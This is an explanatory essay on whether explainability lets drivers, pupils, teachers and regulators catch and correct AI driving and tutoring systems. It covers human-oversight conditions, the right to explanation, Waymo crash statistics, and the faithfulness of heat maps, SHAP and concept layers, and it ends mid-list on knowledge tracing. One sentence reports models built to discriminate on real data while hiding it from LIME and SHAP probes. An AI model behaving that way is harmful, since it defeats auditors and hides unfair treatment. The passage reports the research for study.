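# Why explainability matters for AI that drives cars or teaches children, and whether it lets people intervene

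## What counts as an explanation, and what counts as an intervention?

Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence try to give people the reasons for what an AI system does. This work has applications in driving and education, where AI systems now steer and brake cars, choose a pupil's next exercise, mark essays and flag pupils who seem likely to fail. Supporters of explainability hold that drivers, passengers, pupils and teachers could catch and correct these systems' errors if they knew the reasons behind particular decisions. Testing that claim requires being clear about what an explanation is and what a person can do after receiving one.

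In February 2022 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into "phantom braking" in about 695,000 Tesla cars, after owners' complaints had risen from 99 to 314 in under two months. In the typical complaint, according to NHTSA's closing report, *ODI Resume* (2026), a car with a driver-assistance feature switched on at highway speed lost 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds, although the driver saw no vehicle ahead. Many complaints mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the investigators identified no collisions. NHTSA closed the case in June 2026 without any action by the manufacturer, but added that the closure was not a finding that no defect existed.

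In the invented school case, a twelve-year-old is working on fractions in a tutoring program. She mistypes two answers, so the program lowers its estimate of her skill and gives her problems she mastered a year ago. She can see the easier problems but not the estimate, and she has no control comparable to a car's accelerator.

### Black boxes and the vocabulary of explanation

A programmer writes the rules of a conventional program, so anyone who wants to know why the program did something can look up the rule. A learned model has no written rules to look up. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model's outputs match a collection of examples or earn a high score, and the finished model combines those numbers with an input to compute an output. An engineer can print out every number and still be unable to say which feature of the road made a car brake. Engineers call such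 a model a black box because they can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot read why an input led to a particular output.

An explanation is information given to a person about why a system made a particular decision. For the Tesla driver, it might be a message that the car had classified a shadow as an obstacle. Transparency is broader openness about a system, including its design, data, limits and failures. For example, the driverless-taxi company Waymo described the architecture of its software in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reported that the company was trying to build trust after several incidents in which pets died. A passenger whose taxi had just stopped in the middle of a block would not learn why from Waymo's post.

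A model's interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how its internal workings lead to its outputs. A rule that flags any pupil with ten absences is highly interpretable, but a neural network with many millions of parameters is not.

Explanations also differ in quality and origin. A faithful explanation gives the actual cause of a decision. If a car braked because of a shadow, "obstacle detected in shaded area" is faithful, while "slowing for traffic" is unfaithful even if it sounds sensible. A post hoc explanation comes from a method that plays no part in making the decision. LIME, for example, probes a finished model from outside. *iLLuMinaTE* (2024), a paper on feedback for students, describes post hoc explainers of this type as the most popular approach in education. A built-in explanation comes from a part of the model that the decision must pass through. *Meaningful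 XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) discusses a lesson recommender that rates a learner's knowledge with the Elo system used in chess and shows the results for each unit as coloured bars above the suggested lessons. The bars are a built-in explanation to the extent that the suggestions follow from those ratings.

The literature uses these terms less consistently than these definitions suggest. *Systematic Literature Review* (2025), which surveys explainable AI in education, found no agreed framework for the field and described the field's concepts as hard to define.

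"Intervention" has a similar problem. Education researchers often use the word for extra help that a school gives a pupil. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), for example, lists designing "personalized interventions" among the purposes of explanation. In the debate over control of AI, an intervention is any human act that changes what the system does. An override replaces a single decision with a human one, as when the Tesla drivers used the accelerator. In a takeover, a driver resumes steering or braking. Contestation is a challenge by someone whom the decision affects, and it changes nothing until a person with authority over the system acts on it. Redesign changes the system's later decisions as well. Tesla, for example, released software updates in February and March 2022 that were intended to address unexpected deceleration.

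### How a car drives itself, and who watches the road

For about two decades, engineers built self-driving software as a chain of separate modules, which Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) describe in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*. The car first collects data from sensors such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and locates itself on a map. Perception then turns the data into a description of the objects present, their positions and speeds, and the areas where the car can drive. Prediction forecasts how those objects will move over the next several seconds. Planning computes a safe and comfortable path, and control converts the path into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

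When a car of this design brakes for no visible reason, an engineer can inspect what each module passed to the next. The engineer might find that the perception module detected an object that did not exist, or that it described the scene correctly but the prediction module wrongly forecast that a car in the next lane would cut in. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) identifies this ability to locate the faulty module as the main advantage of the modular design.

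The industry has since moved toward end-to-end learning, in which engineers train the whole path from sensor data to driving action together. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, as the turning point, because a single neural network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules. Developers commonly train such networks first to copy competent human drivers, and then with rewards for safety and smoothness in rare or simulated situations. Some designs omit the intermediate steps altogether. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes a model that receives a camera image, vehicle measurements and a high-level command and directly outputs a driving action, so an engineer investigating an error has no list of objects to check.

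Many end-to-end systems retain more structure than this. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, describes the term "end-to-end" as overloaded and applies it to systems trained around the final driving behaviour, whether or not their parts remain distinct. Waymo says its software passes learned numerical representations between components but also produces readable objects and road features, and that a separate onboard layer checks each proposed path. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that the usual contrast between a learned Tesla and a rule-bound Waymo is greatly exaggerated. Readable outputs help an investigator, but they are not necessarily faithful explanations. A model can compute a list of objects and a path in parallel from the same internal numbers, and the path may depend very little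 on the list.

The role of the person in the car depends on the level of automation. The standard scale, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), runs from 0 to 5. SAE International assigns the following roles at the three levels that matter most for intervention.

| Level | Who watches the road | What the person must do | When the person asks for control |
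|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver | Supervise throughout and intervene whenever necessary | The system disengages immediately |
| 3 | The system, within its design limits | Stay ready to drive on request, or after an evident vehicle failure | The system disengages immediately |
| 4 | The system, within its design limits | Nothing; the person is a passenger | The system may delay the handover |

At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but SAE counts watching and responding to the road as part of driving, so the person behind the wheel is still the driver. The level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, and a single car can offer features at several levels. The level also describes the role the designers intended, so a driver who stops paying attention at Level 2 still has a duty to supervise.

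Nebot and Berrio Perez use the label "L2++" for the newest consumer cars that can steer, brake and handle junctions all the way to a destination while a driver supervises. Such a car can behave like a Level 4 vehicle for most of a trip, but the driver must be ready to take control instantly.

### The kinds of educational AI

Adaptive tutors, or intelligent tutoring systems, choose each problem using a learner model, which is a running estimate of what the pupil knows. Developers can display that estimate and let pupils act on it. *How Learner Control and Explainable Learning Analytics on Skill Mastery* (2024) describes software in which pupils watch their mastery scores change and choose problems according to the expected gain. In such a program, the girl with the mistyped fractions would see her score fall and could choose harder problems.

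Tutoring chatbots are built on large language models, which generate text in reply to what the pupil writes. A chatbot need not keep a separate estimate of the pupil's knowledge, so the developer may have no learner model to display. If the pupil asks why the chatbot gave a hint, it generates more text, which may or may not name the actual cause.

Risk predictors use records such as attendance, marks and online activity to estimate how likely a pupil is to fail or drop out. Their output usually goes to adults, so a pupil may notice only the consequence, such as a meeting with a counsellor. Automated graders score essays or test answers. An explanation could identify the passages that lowered the score, and the natural intervention is for a teacher to mark the work again.

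### Who needs an explanation, and what can they do with it?

*Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2021) sorts the audiences for driving explanations into people in and around the vehicle, people who build or repair it, and people who judge it afterwards, such as regulators, insurers and accident investigators. Their needs conflict. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) points out that a brief reason may satisfy a user with little technical knowledge, whereas an engineer needs enough detail to debug the system. Researchers have often not said who their explanations are for. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024) reviewed 135 papers and found that only 67 specified the audience.

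| Person | What an explanation could clarify | Interventions open to the person | Rough timescale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Whether the car has misread the road | Brake, steer, accelerate, switch the feature off | Seconds |
| Passenger in a driverless car | Why the car has stopped or turned off the route | Ask the car to stop, call the operator | Seconds to minutes |
| Remote assistant | What is blocking a stranded car | Send the car information or advice | Seconds to minutes |
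| Engineer | The cause of a repeated error | Retrain or redesign the software | Weeks to months |
| Accident investigator | The cause of a crash | Recommend changes to the maker or regulator | Months to years |
| Pupil | Why the work or the mark changed | Choose other work where the program allows it, ask a teacher | Minutes to days |
| Parent | The basis of a grade or a risk flag | Request a review, appeal | Days to months |
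| Teacher | Whether an estimate fits the pupil | Reassign work, change a mark, disregard a flag | Minutes to days |
| School | Whether errors fall on particular groups of pupils | Change the settings, replace the product | Months |

The phantom-braking case covered much of this range. Drivers had a few seconds to respond, and they could see what they needed to know through the windscreen. NHTSA took more than four years, and its investigators could use a different kind of fact, which was that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. A driver could not have used that information in a few seconds. Short and long interventions can also influence each other. Nebot and Berrio Perez note that developers can use drivers' corrections as training signals for the next version of a car's software.

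### Four conditions for effective oversight

A person may formally have a way to intervene and still be unable to use it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) offer a way to analyse this difference. They take risk reduction to be the main purpose of human oversight, and argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

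Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone reviewing an AI ranking of university applicants may need only the right to disregard it. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. They define epistemic access as a person's "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". This covers what the system is doing, what risks exist, which interventions are possible, and what each would do.

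Self-control is the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow through with it. Exhaustion can remove it, and so can boredom. For example, a job monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles could be so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Someone who wants to reduce the risk and weighs the interests of others properly has fitting intentions. A racist who oversees university admissions and deliberately overrides high rankings for applicants of colour has the power and the knowledge but lacks fitting intentions, and so is ineffective. All four conditions come in degrees, and words such as "sufficient" are deliberately vague because a robot and an admissions tool require different amounts. Meaningful human control, a related but separate notion in philosophy, also requires that someone can trace the system's conduct to a person who understands it.

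Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight and mark which of the conditions each one usually affects. "System understandability", their heading for explainable AI techniques, contributes only to epistemic access. A stop button contributes only to causal power, and training can support all four conditions. They derived the list by reasoning rather than experiment, and they say that parts of it need considerable empirical research. The central point still seems sound, because an explanation can make a person aware of a control but can't add one that is missing.

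Even epistemic access requires more than an explanation, since a person can know the reason for a past decision without knowing what will happen if they intervene. Sometimes it requires no explanation. The Tesla drivers could see an empty road and had a working pedal, so they could override the braking without knowing its cause. The girl with the fractions, by contrast, could receive an accurate, clear message that two wrong answers had lowered her score, and only she would know that both were typing slips. But unless the program accepts corrections or a teacher can change the setting, she would still be doing last year's work.

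The conditions can also affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports a drone-oversight experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and perceived a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash. These are self-reports, not tests of what participants knew, but they suggest that people who have no real option may also feel that they understand less. The paper advises designers to make sure that overseers have a meaningful choice and can prevent bad outcomes, even where decision support improves their knowledge.

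## Why should people be able to question an AI that drives or teaches?

The case for explaining an AI system's decisions to the people they affect has five premises:

1. An AI system that drives or teaches makes decisions that can seriously affect people.
2. The system sometimes makes mistakes.
3. The people affected often cannot see why the system made a particular decision.
4. People who do not know the reason for a decision cannot effectively object to it or correct it.
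5. People should be able to object to mistaken decisions that seriously affect them, and to get them corrected.

The conclusion is that people should receive explanations of these decisions. Premises 2, 3 and 4 are empirical, so evidence could count against them. Premise 1 is mostly empirical, although calling an effect "serious" takes some moral judgement. Premise 5 is moral, and the conclusion depends on it because facts about errors and ignorance cannot show that anyone owes anyone an explanation. The argument also assumes that the drawbacks of providing explanations, such as making the system less accurate, are not too great. Many critics reject that assumption.

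Examples of AI mistakes are easy to find. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) describes how Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway. He adds that engineers generally find such mistakes only through extensive testing, because they do not understand the systems well enough to predict them.

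The weakest part of the argument is the claim that people cannot object to an AI's decision or correct it without knowing the reason for it. The phantom-braking drivers, for example, could see the error and override it without knowing why the car braked. A more defensible claim is that people often need the reason when they cannot detect the error themselves or have to persuade someone else to correct it.

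### Safety, autonomy, accountability and fairness

People who accept the argument may have quite different concerns. One is safety, since drivers, teachers and engineers who know the reasons for an AI's decisions may catch errors before anyone gets hurt. Because this concern is entirely about results, safety would be a reason to withhold explanations if they distracted drivers and caused crashes.

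Autonomy is a person's ability to direct their own life. Buijsman attributes to Vaassen (2022) the view that people need explanations to shape their lives according to their own goals. If a pupil doesn't know that two wrong answers are holding her back, she can only guess at what to do, rather than decide to redo them. On this view she loses some autonomy even if the program has chosen good exercises for her. Autonomy seems to matter less in a self-driving taxi, since a passenger's plans rarely depend on why the car changed lanes.

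Accountability matters after harm has occurred. *Explainability*, Omeiza and Kunze's guidance on automated driving, connects accountability with calling someone "to account". According to Buijsman, an opaque system makes this harder because the human decision-maker can blame the AI, and nobody may know why it erred. Investigators also need the explanation to be faithful, since a false one could lead the manufacturer to repair the wrong part or a court to blame the wrong person.

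Fairness depends partly on whether a system treats similar people alike. A family might want to know whether a pupil's postcode contributed to a warning that she is likely to drop out. But a system can be biased even if the explanation of one decision reveals nothing wrong, because some biases appear only across hundreds of pupils. Finding them requires data about the whole system.

### Errors on the road and in the classroom

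A driving error usually takes seconds and often leaves physical damage, witnesses and sensor recordings, so the people involved know that something happened even if they don't know why. A teaching error can continue for months without anyone noticing. If a tutoring program underestimates a pupil and gives her easy work, her parents may see only the easy work and conclude that she finds the subject difficult. The error can also be hard to detect because a pupil who never receives harder problems can't show that she can solve them.

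It is also hard for children to object to what an AI teaches them. A pupil uses a teaching program because she does not yet know the material, so she may not recognise a wrong method for dividing fractions. The school chose the program, and she may have no way to refuse it. An adult who buys a car with driver assistance or hails a driverless taxi has more choice, although the pedestrians and cyclists around the car do not.

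These differences affect when an explanation is useful. A driver or pedestrian may have no time to use one during an emergency and will mostly want it afterwards. A pupil or teacher could use one while the error is still happening, and it might be their only sign of the error. But a school can often repair a teaching error once somebody finds it, while nobody can undo a fatal crash. This strengthens the case for preventing errors on the road by any means that works, whether or not anyone can explain the system.

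### Vredenburgh's right to explanation

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a model that rated teachers and informed decisions about whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain why. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh discusses the case and argues that people have a moral right to explanation.

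Vredenburgh holds that a right limits what decision-makers may do, and that a proposed right must meet three conditions. It must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only tolerable burdens, meaning that nobody could reasonably reject the arrangement.

She calls the interest at stake "informed self-advocacy", meaning the abilities people need to look after themselves within an institution: influencing its rules, planning their conduct around them, and getting mistakes and unfairness put right. She argues that this interest is weighty enough to support a right in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, because officials there hold power over important parts of their lives.

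One objection is that people need only evidence of wrongdoing, not an explanation. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill jobs and was rejected every time. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Nobody explained the rejections, but his father used the score to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh replies that Behm's father was a retired lawyer, whereas most applicants would not know why employers cared about the score or whether employers had good reason to, and so would not realise they had anything to contest.

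A complete account of each decision would be expensive to produce, and few people could understand it. Vredenburgh therefore proposes that decision-makers instead describe the relevant rules at a high level and give the reasons for them. People should also learn what generally helps someone satisfy those rules, and experts comparable to welfare caseworkers should help them use this information for free.

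She illustrates the value of general rules with an algorithm that the Australian government used to detect overpaid welfare benefits. It assumed that people earned their income evenly across the year, so it overstated seasonal workers' income when they earned little. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debts without seeing how the algorithm had handled their own case.

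Vredenburgh's right is therefore closer to a right to know how a system works, with an adviser to help, than to a right to a reason for every decision. It suits schools well because a school has authority over its pupils, most of them cannot leave, and marks affect their later opportunities. If the girl who mistyped two answers knew the program's general rule for lowering its estimates, she could work out what had happened to her, and a teacher could serve as the free expert.

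The right is harder to apply to cars. A taxi passenger can usually travel some other way, so she has a weaker claim to it. A pedestrian hit by a car never agreed to take part, but a description of the car's general rules may not help her much, because she wants to know whether the car detected her on that occasion.

Some models are also too complex for anyone to state their rules both simply and accurately. Vredenburgh's answer depends on the stakes. If a procedure imposes serious harms or withholds things people are entitled to, and they have no opportunity to learn how to comply, the right to explanation rules it out. If it distributes benefits, a more abstract explanation can be enough. She also warns that people denied state benefits cannot use an explanation to overturn the denial unless there is an appeals process.

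*No right to an explanation*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, however, argues that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. The argument covers higher-level explanations as well as explanations of specific bureaucratic decisions, so Vredenburgh cannot avoid it simply by asking for less detail.

### The case for preferring accuracy

Other critics hold that people should judge an AI system by its results. Buijsman sets out several versions of this view before arguing against it.

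London (2019) draws on medicine, where doctors have often used effective treatments without understanding why they work. If a hospital chose a less accurate diagnostic system because its doctors could understand it, some diseases would go undiagnosed and some patients would have unnecessary tests. The same reasoning applies to cars. If an opaque driving system would cause ten serious crashes a year in a city and a more understandable one would cause fifteen, a regulator who insisted on the second would be accepting five extra crashes a year for the sake of better explanations.

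Supporters of this view can set a demanding standard for reliability. Durán and Jongsma (2021) think that doctors can justifiably trust a reliable system that they cannot explain, but they judge reliability by how developers built and maintained the system and whether experts regard its outputs as good evidence for the decision, as well as by test scores. A system that rates criminality from photographs of faces, an example from Buijsman, would fail this standard even if it did well on a technical test.

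In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) argues that people can get what they want from interpretability by other means. A system's record of reliability can justify relying on it. An auditor can detect discrimination by comparing outcomes across groups, without looking inside the model. This point is strong, since auditors need data on many people anyway. Krishnan also suggests that when a person and the system disagree, it is enough to know which features the system used. Buijsman doubts this, because experiments that showed people the importance of each feature produced little or no improvement in their decisions.

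Robbins (2019) would narrow the demand for explanations to decisions, rather than every process. Nobody needs a reason for each small steering correction, but a school that moves a pupil to a lower set should be able to justify the move. Buijsman similarly thinks people can use opaque AI for support in high-risk settings as long as they can explain the final decision without referring to the AI. He advises against systems that largely make the decision and leave a person to check the output.

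Critics also point out that people explain themselves unreliably. A driver who was looking at his phone may insist that the cyclist came out of nowhere. A teacher may sincerely give tidy reasons for a mark that depended more on the pupil's handwriting. London asks why AI should meet a higher standard than people do. Buijsman replies that even an imperfect explanation gives other people something to evaluate. A head of department can compare the teacher's reasons with the essay and may find that they don't fit. This seems right, so although the unreliability of human explanations is a reason not to demand perfect ones from AI, it is a poor reason to demand none.

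It is uncertain how much accuracy people must give up for explanations. Buijsman cites several studies that looked for a clear trade-off and found none. London's argument is no reason to choose an opaque system when an understandable one performs as well.

In the main reply, Buijsman accepts that results are what matter but argues that accurate systems do not always produce good ones. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) asked people to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Participants without AI help were right 55.5% of the time, and those who saw suggestions from an 86% accurate system were right 53.9% of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when it differed from the system's. Dell'Acqua (2022) found the opposite problem among 181 professional recruiters. Those with an 85% accurate system put in less effort and did worse overall than those with a 75% accurate one.

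These experiments show that a system's accuracy is a poor guide to the accuracy of the people who use it. They give less support to the idea that explanations would solve this problem. Buijsman acknowledges that common types of explanation have done little to improve performance, although explanations designed to make a particular task easier to check have helped in a few studies.

His reply also depends on a person deciding what to do with the system's output. A teacher can ignore a risk score or trust it too much. A driverless car has no such person, so its own reliability largely determines what happens. The argument for putting accuracy first is therefore strongest for driverless cars.

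### Waymo's safety record

Waymo has a longer published safety record than any other driverless-car operator, partly because it releases its mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reviews the studies that compare Waymo's crash rates with human drivers'. The largest of these published in a peer-reviewed journal is Waymo's own, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025). eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that study's main results.

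A more independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by car insurers. For *Rise of the machines*, a preprint submitted to a journal, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They did this because companies had to report even trivial contacts, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. Waymo had 64 reportable crashes in driverless operation, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

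| Source | Driverless miles | Comparison group | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues (Waymo, peer-reviewed) | 56.7 million | Human benchmarks from police-reported crashes and state mileage | 85% fewer suspected serious injuries; 92% fewer pedestrian crashes |
| Teoh and colleagues (IIHS, preprint) | About 50 million | Human drivers in the same urban areas and years, excluding freeways | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes; 81% fewer injury crashes |
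| Waymo (company figures to June 2026) | Over 270 million | Waymo's human benchmarks for five metropolitan areas | 82% fewer injury crashes; 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths |

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than among drivers overall. The reductions were nearly as large relative to newer cars with driver-assistance features.

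The exact size of the advantage is less certain, because Teoh and colleagues had to rely on Waymo's mileage and on crash descriptions written by the companies. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and slightly higher in Austin, where it had driven few miles. The human rate includes crashes by drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison is with average driving, not careful driving.

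Injury figures are also harder to interpret because driverless cars often travel empty. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 cars had nobody inside, which left fewer people to injure. In a preprint covering all US driverless operators, Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent gap between driverless and human-driven vehicles in how often a fairly severe crash injures someone. Empty cars don't explain the difference in the number of crashes, though. Researchers using several methods with different weaknesses have found that Waymo's cars crash less often, which is good evidence for the places where they have operated.

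There is much less data on deaths. The IIHS study recorded no fatal Waymo crashes, but human drivers had only about 0.02 fatal crash involvements per million miles. At that rate, they would have about one in 50 million miles, so finding none reveals little.

These averages are more useful than an explanation of any single manoeuvre to someone deciding whether to ride in a Waymo, or to a regulator deciding whether to permit the service. The accuracy-first view is persuasive for those decisions, but less so once a crash has happened. Suppose a driverless car hits a cyclist, and the company tells her truthfully that its cars crash 68% less often than people do. She still does not know whether the car detected her, whether a careful driver would have stopped, or whether the same fault could injure someone else next week.

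A car can have a low overall crash rate and still have a rare fault that keeps recurring. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was the main contributor in five of the 64 crashes and possibly in five more. Only three of the 64 involved cyclists. The estimated cyclist crash rate was 1.19 times the human rate, but the margin of error ran from 0.38 to 3.69, so the study cannot show whether Waymo was safer or more dangerous for cyclists. Waymo's larger peer-reviewed study found far fewer cyclist crashes, but an injured cyclist could not learn from either study why a car had failed to avoid her.

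Crash rates also leave out harmful behaviour that doesn't end in a collision. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) mentions cars that parked in bicycle lanes, passed school buses and blocked emergency vehicles. The National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation in 2026 after a Waymo struck a nine-year-old in a school zone in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Investigators need to know what caused a particular crash so that they can prevent the next one, even if the company's average safety record is excellent.

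### What a similar record for AI tutors would require

Anyone who wants to extend the accuracy-first argument to education needs comparable evidence about AI tutors. It is unclear whether anyone has assembled it.

A list of an AI's failures is hard to interpret without knowing how much the AI was used. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compares the number of reported driverless-car incidents in California with the miles driven. The number of incidents rose very slightly over time while the rate per mile fell, although neither trend was statistically significant. Without the mileage, a reader could mistake growth in driving for a decline in safety. For a tutoring program, researchers might instead count the exercises it assigned or the essays it marked. They would also need to know how often human teachers make the same mistakes with similar pupils.

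The crash studies depended on a federal rule that requires companies to report crashes, and on Waymo's decision to publish its mileage. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that researchers cannot calculate crash rates for companies that keep their mileage private. An education authority could require tutoring companies to report errors, but somebody would first have to notice them. A trial showing that pupils with an AI tutor gained more on a test would be useful evidence of the tutor's average effect, but it would not count the pupils the program had misjudged.

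It may also be hard to agree on what counts as an error. Everyone can recognise a crash, but suppose a risk predictor flags a pupil as likely to fail, the school gives her extra help, and she passes. The prediction could have been wrong, or it could have been right and prompted the help that enabled her to pass. Buijsman makes the general point that accuracy is difficult to define when a system's outputs change the situation it is predicting. The pupil's results cannot show whether the flag was justified, so a parent who wants to know would have to ask what it was based on.

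## How are explanations produced, and do they report the real cause?

To tell a parent why a risk predictor flagged her daughter, a school needs a way to get the reason out of the model. For driving and teaching systems, engineers mostly use heat maps over images, scores for each piece of input data, layers of named concepts, or reasons that a language model writes. Any of these methods can give a plausible explanation that is wrong about the cause.

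Researchers can test whether an explanation reports the real cause by changing the supposed cause and checking whether the behavior changes. If a car braked because of a shadow, removing the shadow from the camera image should stop the braking. Researchers can also scramble the model, which should change any explanation that reflects what the model learned. Most tests of faithfulness rely on one of these two ideas.

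### Heat maps over a camera image

An engineer makes a heat map from a camera image, a trained model and one of the model's outputs, such as the braking force. In the simplest version, software calculates how much the braking force would change if each pixel were slightly brighter or darker, and colours the pixels with the largest effect red. Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, uses the network's later layers, which respond to larger regions, so it produces smooth patches rather than scattered dots. Other heat maps show attention, the weight some networks give to each region as they combine information.

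A heat map shows where the important pixels are, but not how the model interpreted them. If a car brakes on an empty road and the map highlights a patch of tarmac ahead, the cause could be a shadow, the lane marking under it or a change in the road surface. An engineer would have to edit the image and rerun the model to find out which. Maps that measure the effect of tiny changes to each pixel can also miss obvious causes. Slightly changing one pixel in the middle of a lorry may have almost no effect on the braking, even though the car would not have braked without the lorry.

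In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heat maps depend on what a model has learned. They replaced the learned numbers in trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. The simple pixel maps and Grad-CAM changed, as they should have. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM continued to outline the object after the later layers were random. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and has learned nothing. Someone looking at such a map would probably think the model had found the right object, even though the outline came mostly from the picture itself.

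This is an old result, and the test is easy to pass. A heat map that changes when the model changes depends on the model in some way, but it may still highlight the wrong part of the road.

### Shapley values for a dropout prediction

School records have named features, such as absences and marks, so an explanation can give each one a score. LIME estimates these scores by fitting a simple model that approximates the original near one case. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly among the players. SHAP gives each feature in a pupil's record a positive or negative number. These numbers add up to the difference between the model's prediction for that pupil and a reference prediction, usually the average.

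Let N be the set of all n features, and let v(S) be the prediction when the model has only the features in the set S. The Shapley value of feature i is:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is the change in the prediction when feature i is added to the features in S. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The formula therefore gives the average change in the prediction from adding feature i, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

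Suppose a dropout predictor uses only absences, marks and postcode, and gives one pupil a risk of 60%, compared with an average of 10%.

| Features the model has | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Absences | 30% |
| Marks | 22% |
| Postcode | 10% |
| Absences and marks | 54% |
| Absences and postcode | 36% |
| Marks and postcode | 22% |
| All three | 60% |

Marks, postcode and absences can be added in six possible orders. Absences come first in two of them and add 20 points each time. They add 32 points when they follow marks alone, 26 when they follow postcode alone, and 38 in each of the two orders where they come last. Their average contribution across the six orders is 29 points. The same calculation gives 18 points to marks and 3 to postcode, and the three values add up to the 50-point gap.

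Without the postcode, the prediction would be 54%, because in this model postcode adds six points when a pupil has many absences, as this one does, and nothing otherwise. The Shapley value of 3 is calculated exactly, but it averages those two situations, although only the first applies to her. A family could easily misread it to mean that the prediction would be 57% without the postcode.

A model also can't normally run with a feature missing, so the software must fill the gap. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (Padi, Morampudi and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to do this for models built from decision trees. One replaces the missing feature with values from other pupils. The other follows the trees and weights each branch by the share of the training data that went down it. When features are related, as absences and marks usually are, the two methods can divide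 the credit between them differently, and neither is simply the correct one.

Even an accurate Shapley value explains only the model's prediction, not why the pupil is struggling. Absences might raise her predicted risk because they often accompany illness or trouble at home, in which case pressing her to attend more would not address the problem. Someone could also tamper with the explanation. Slack and colleagues (2020) built models that discriminated on real data but not on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP use to probe a model, so the explanations hid the discrimination.

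### Concept layers

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh and colleagues proposed building the explanation into the model. The first part of their network scores an image on a list of concepts that people chose in advance, and the second part makes the decision from those scores alone. For knee X-rays, the model judged how severe the arthritis was from concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. These models were about as accurate as ordinary ones in the paper's main experiments. A driving version might score "pedestrian near the kerb" and "red light ahead" before choosing a speed. CW-Net is one attempt to use concepts in a real self-driving car.

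The scores are a built-in explanation, but their names can be misleading. Engineers train the "pedestrian" score on labelled examples, and it may also rise for shadows that look like people. If a shadow made the car brake this way, a message that it braked for a pedestrian would correctly identify the score that caused the braking, even though no pedestrian was there.

Scores can also carry information that their names do not suggest. The difference between scores of 0.58 and 0.62 might encode something about the weather that the second part of the network uses, if training happened to make that useful. Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this kind of leakage. Forcing each concept to be a plain yes or no reduces it but usually lowers accuracy. A concept layer is also limited to the concepts its designers thought of, so explanations cannot include "reflection in a shop window" if nobody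 listed it.

### What a teacher can question in a learner model

Some learner models need no separate explanation because their own numbers have a meaning. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Intelligent Education*, describe knowledge tracing as the task of following a pupil's knowledge as it changes over time. The classic method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, dates from work by Corbett and Anderson in the mid-1990s. It treats each skill as either mastered or not mastered and uses four numbers:

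- **Prior mastery:** the probability that the pupil had already mastered the skill before this answer.
- **Slip:** the probability that a pupil who has mastered the skill answers wrongly anyway.
- **Guess:** the probability that a pupil who has not mastered it answers correctly.
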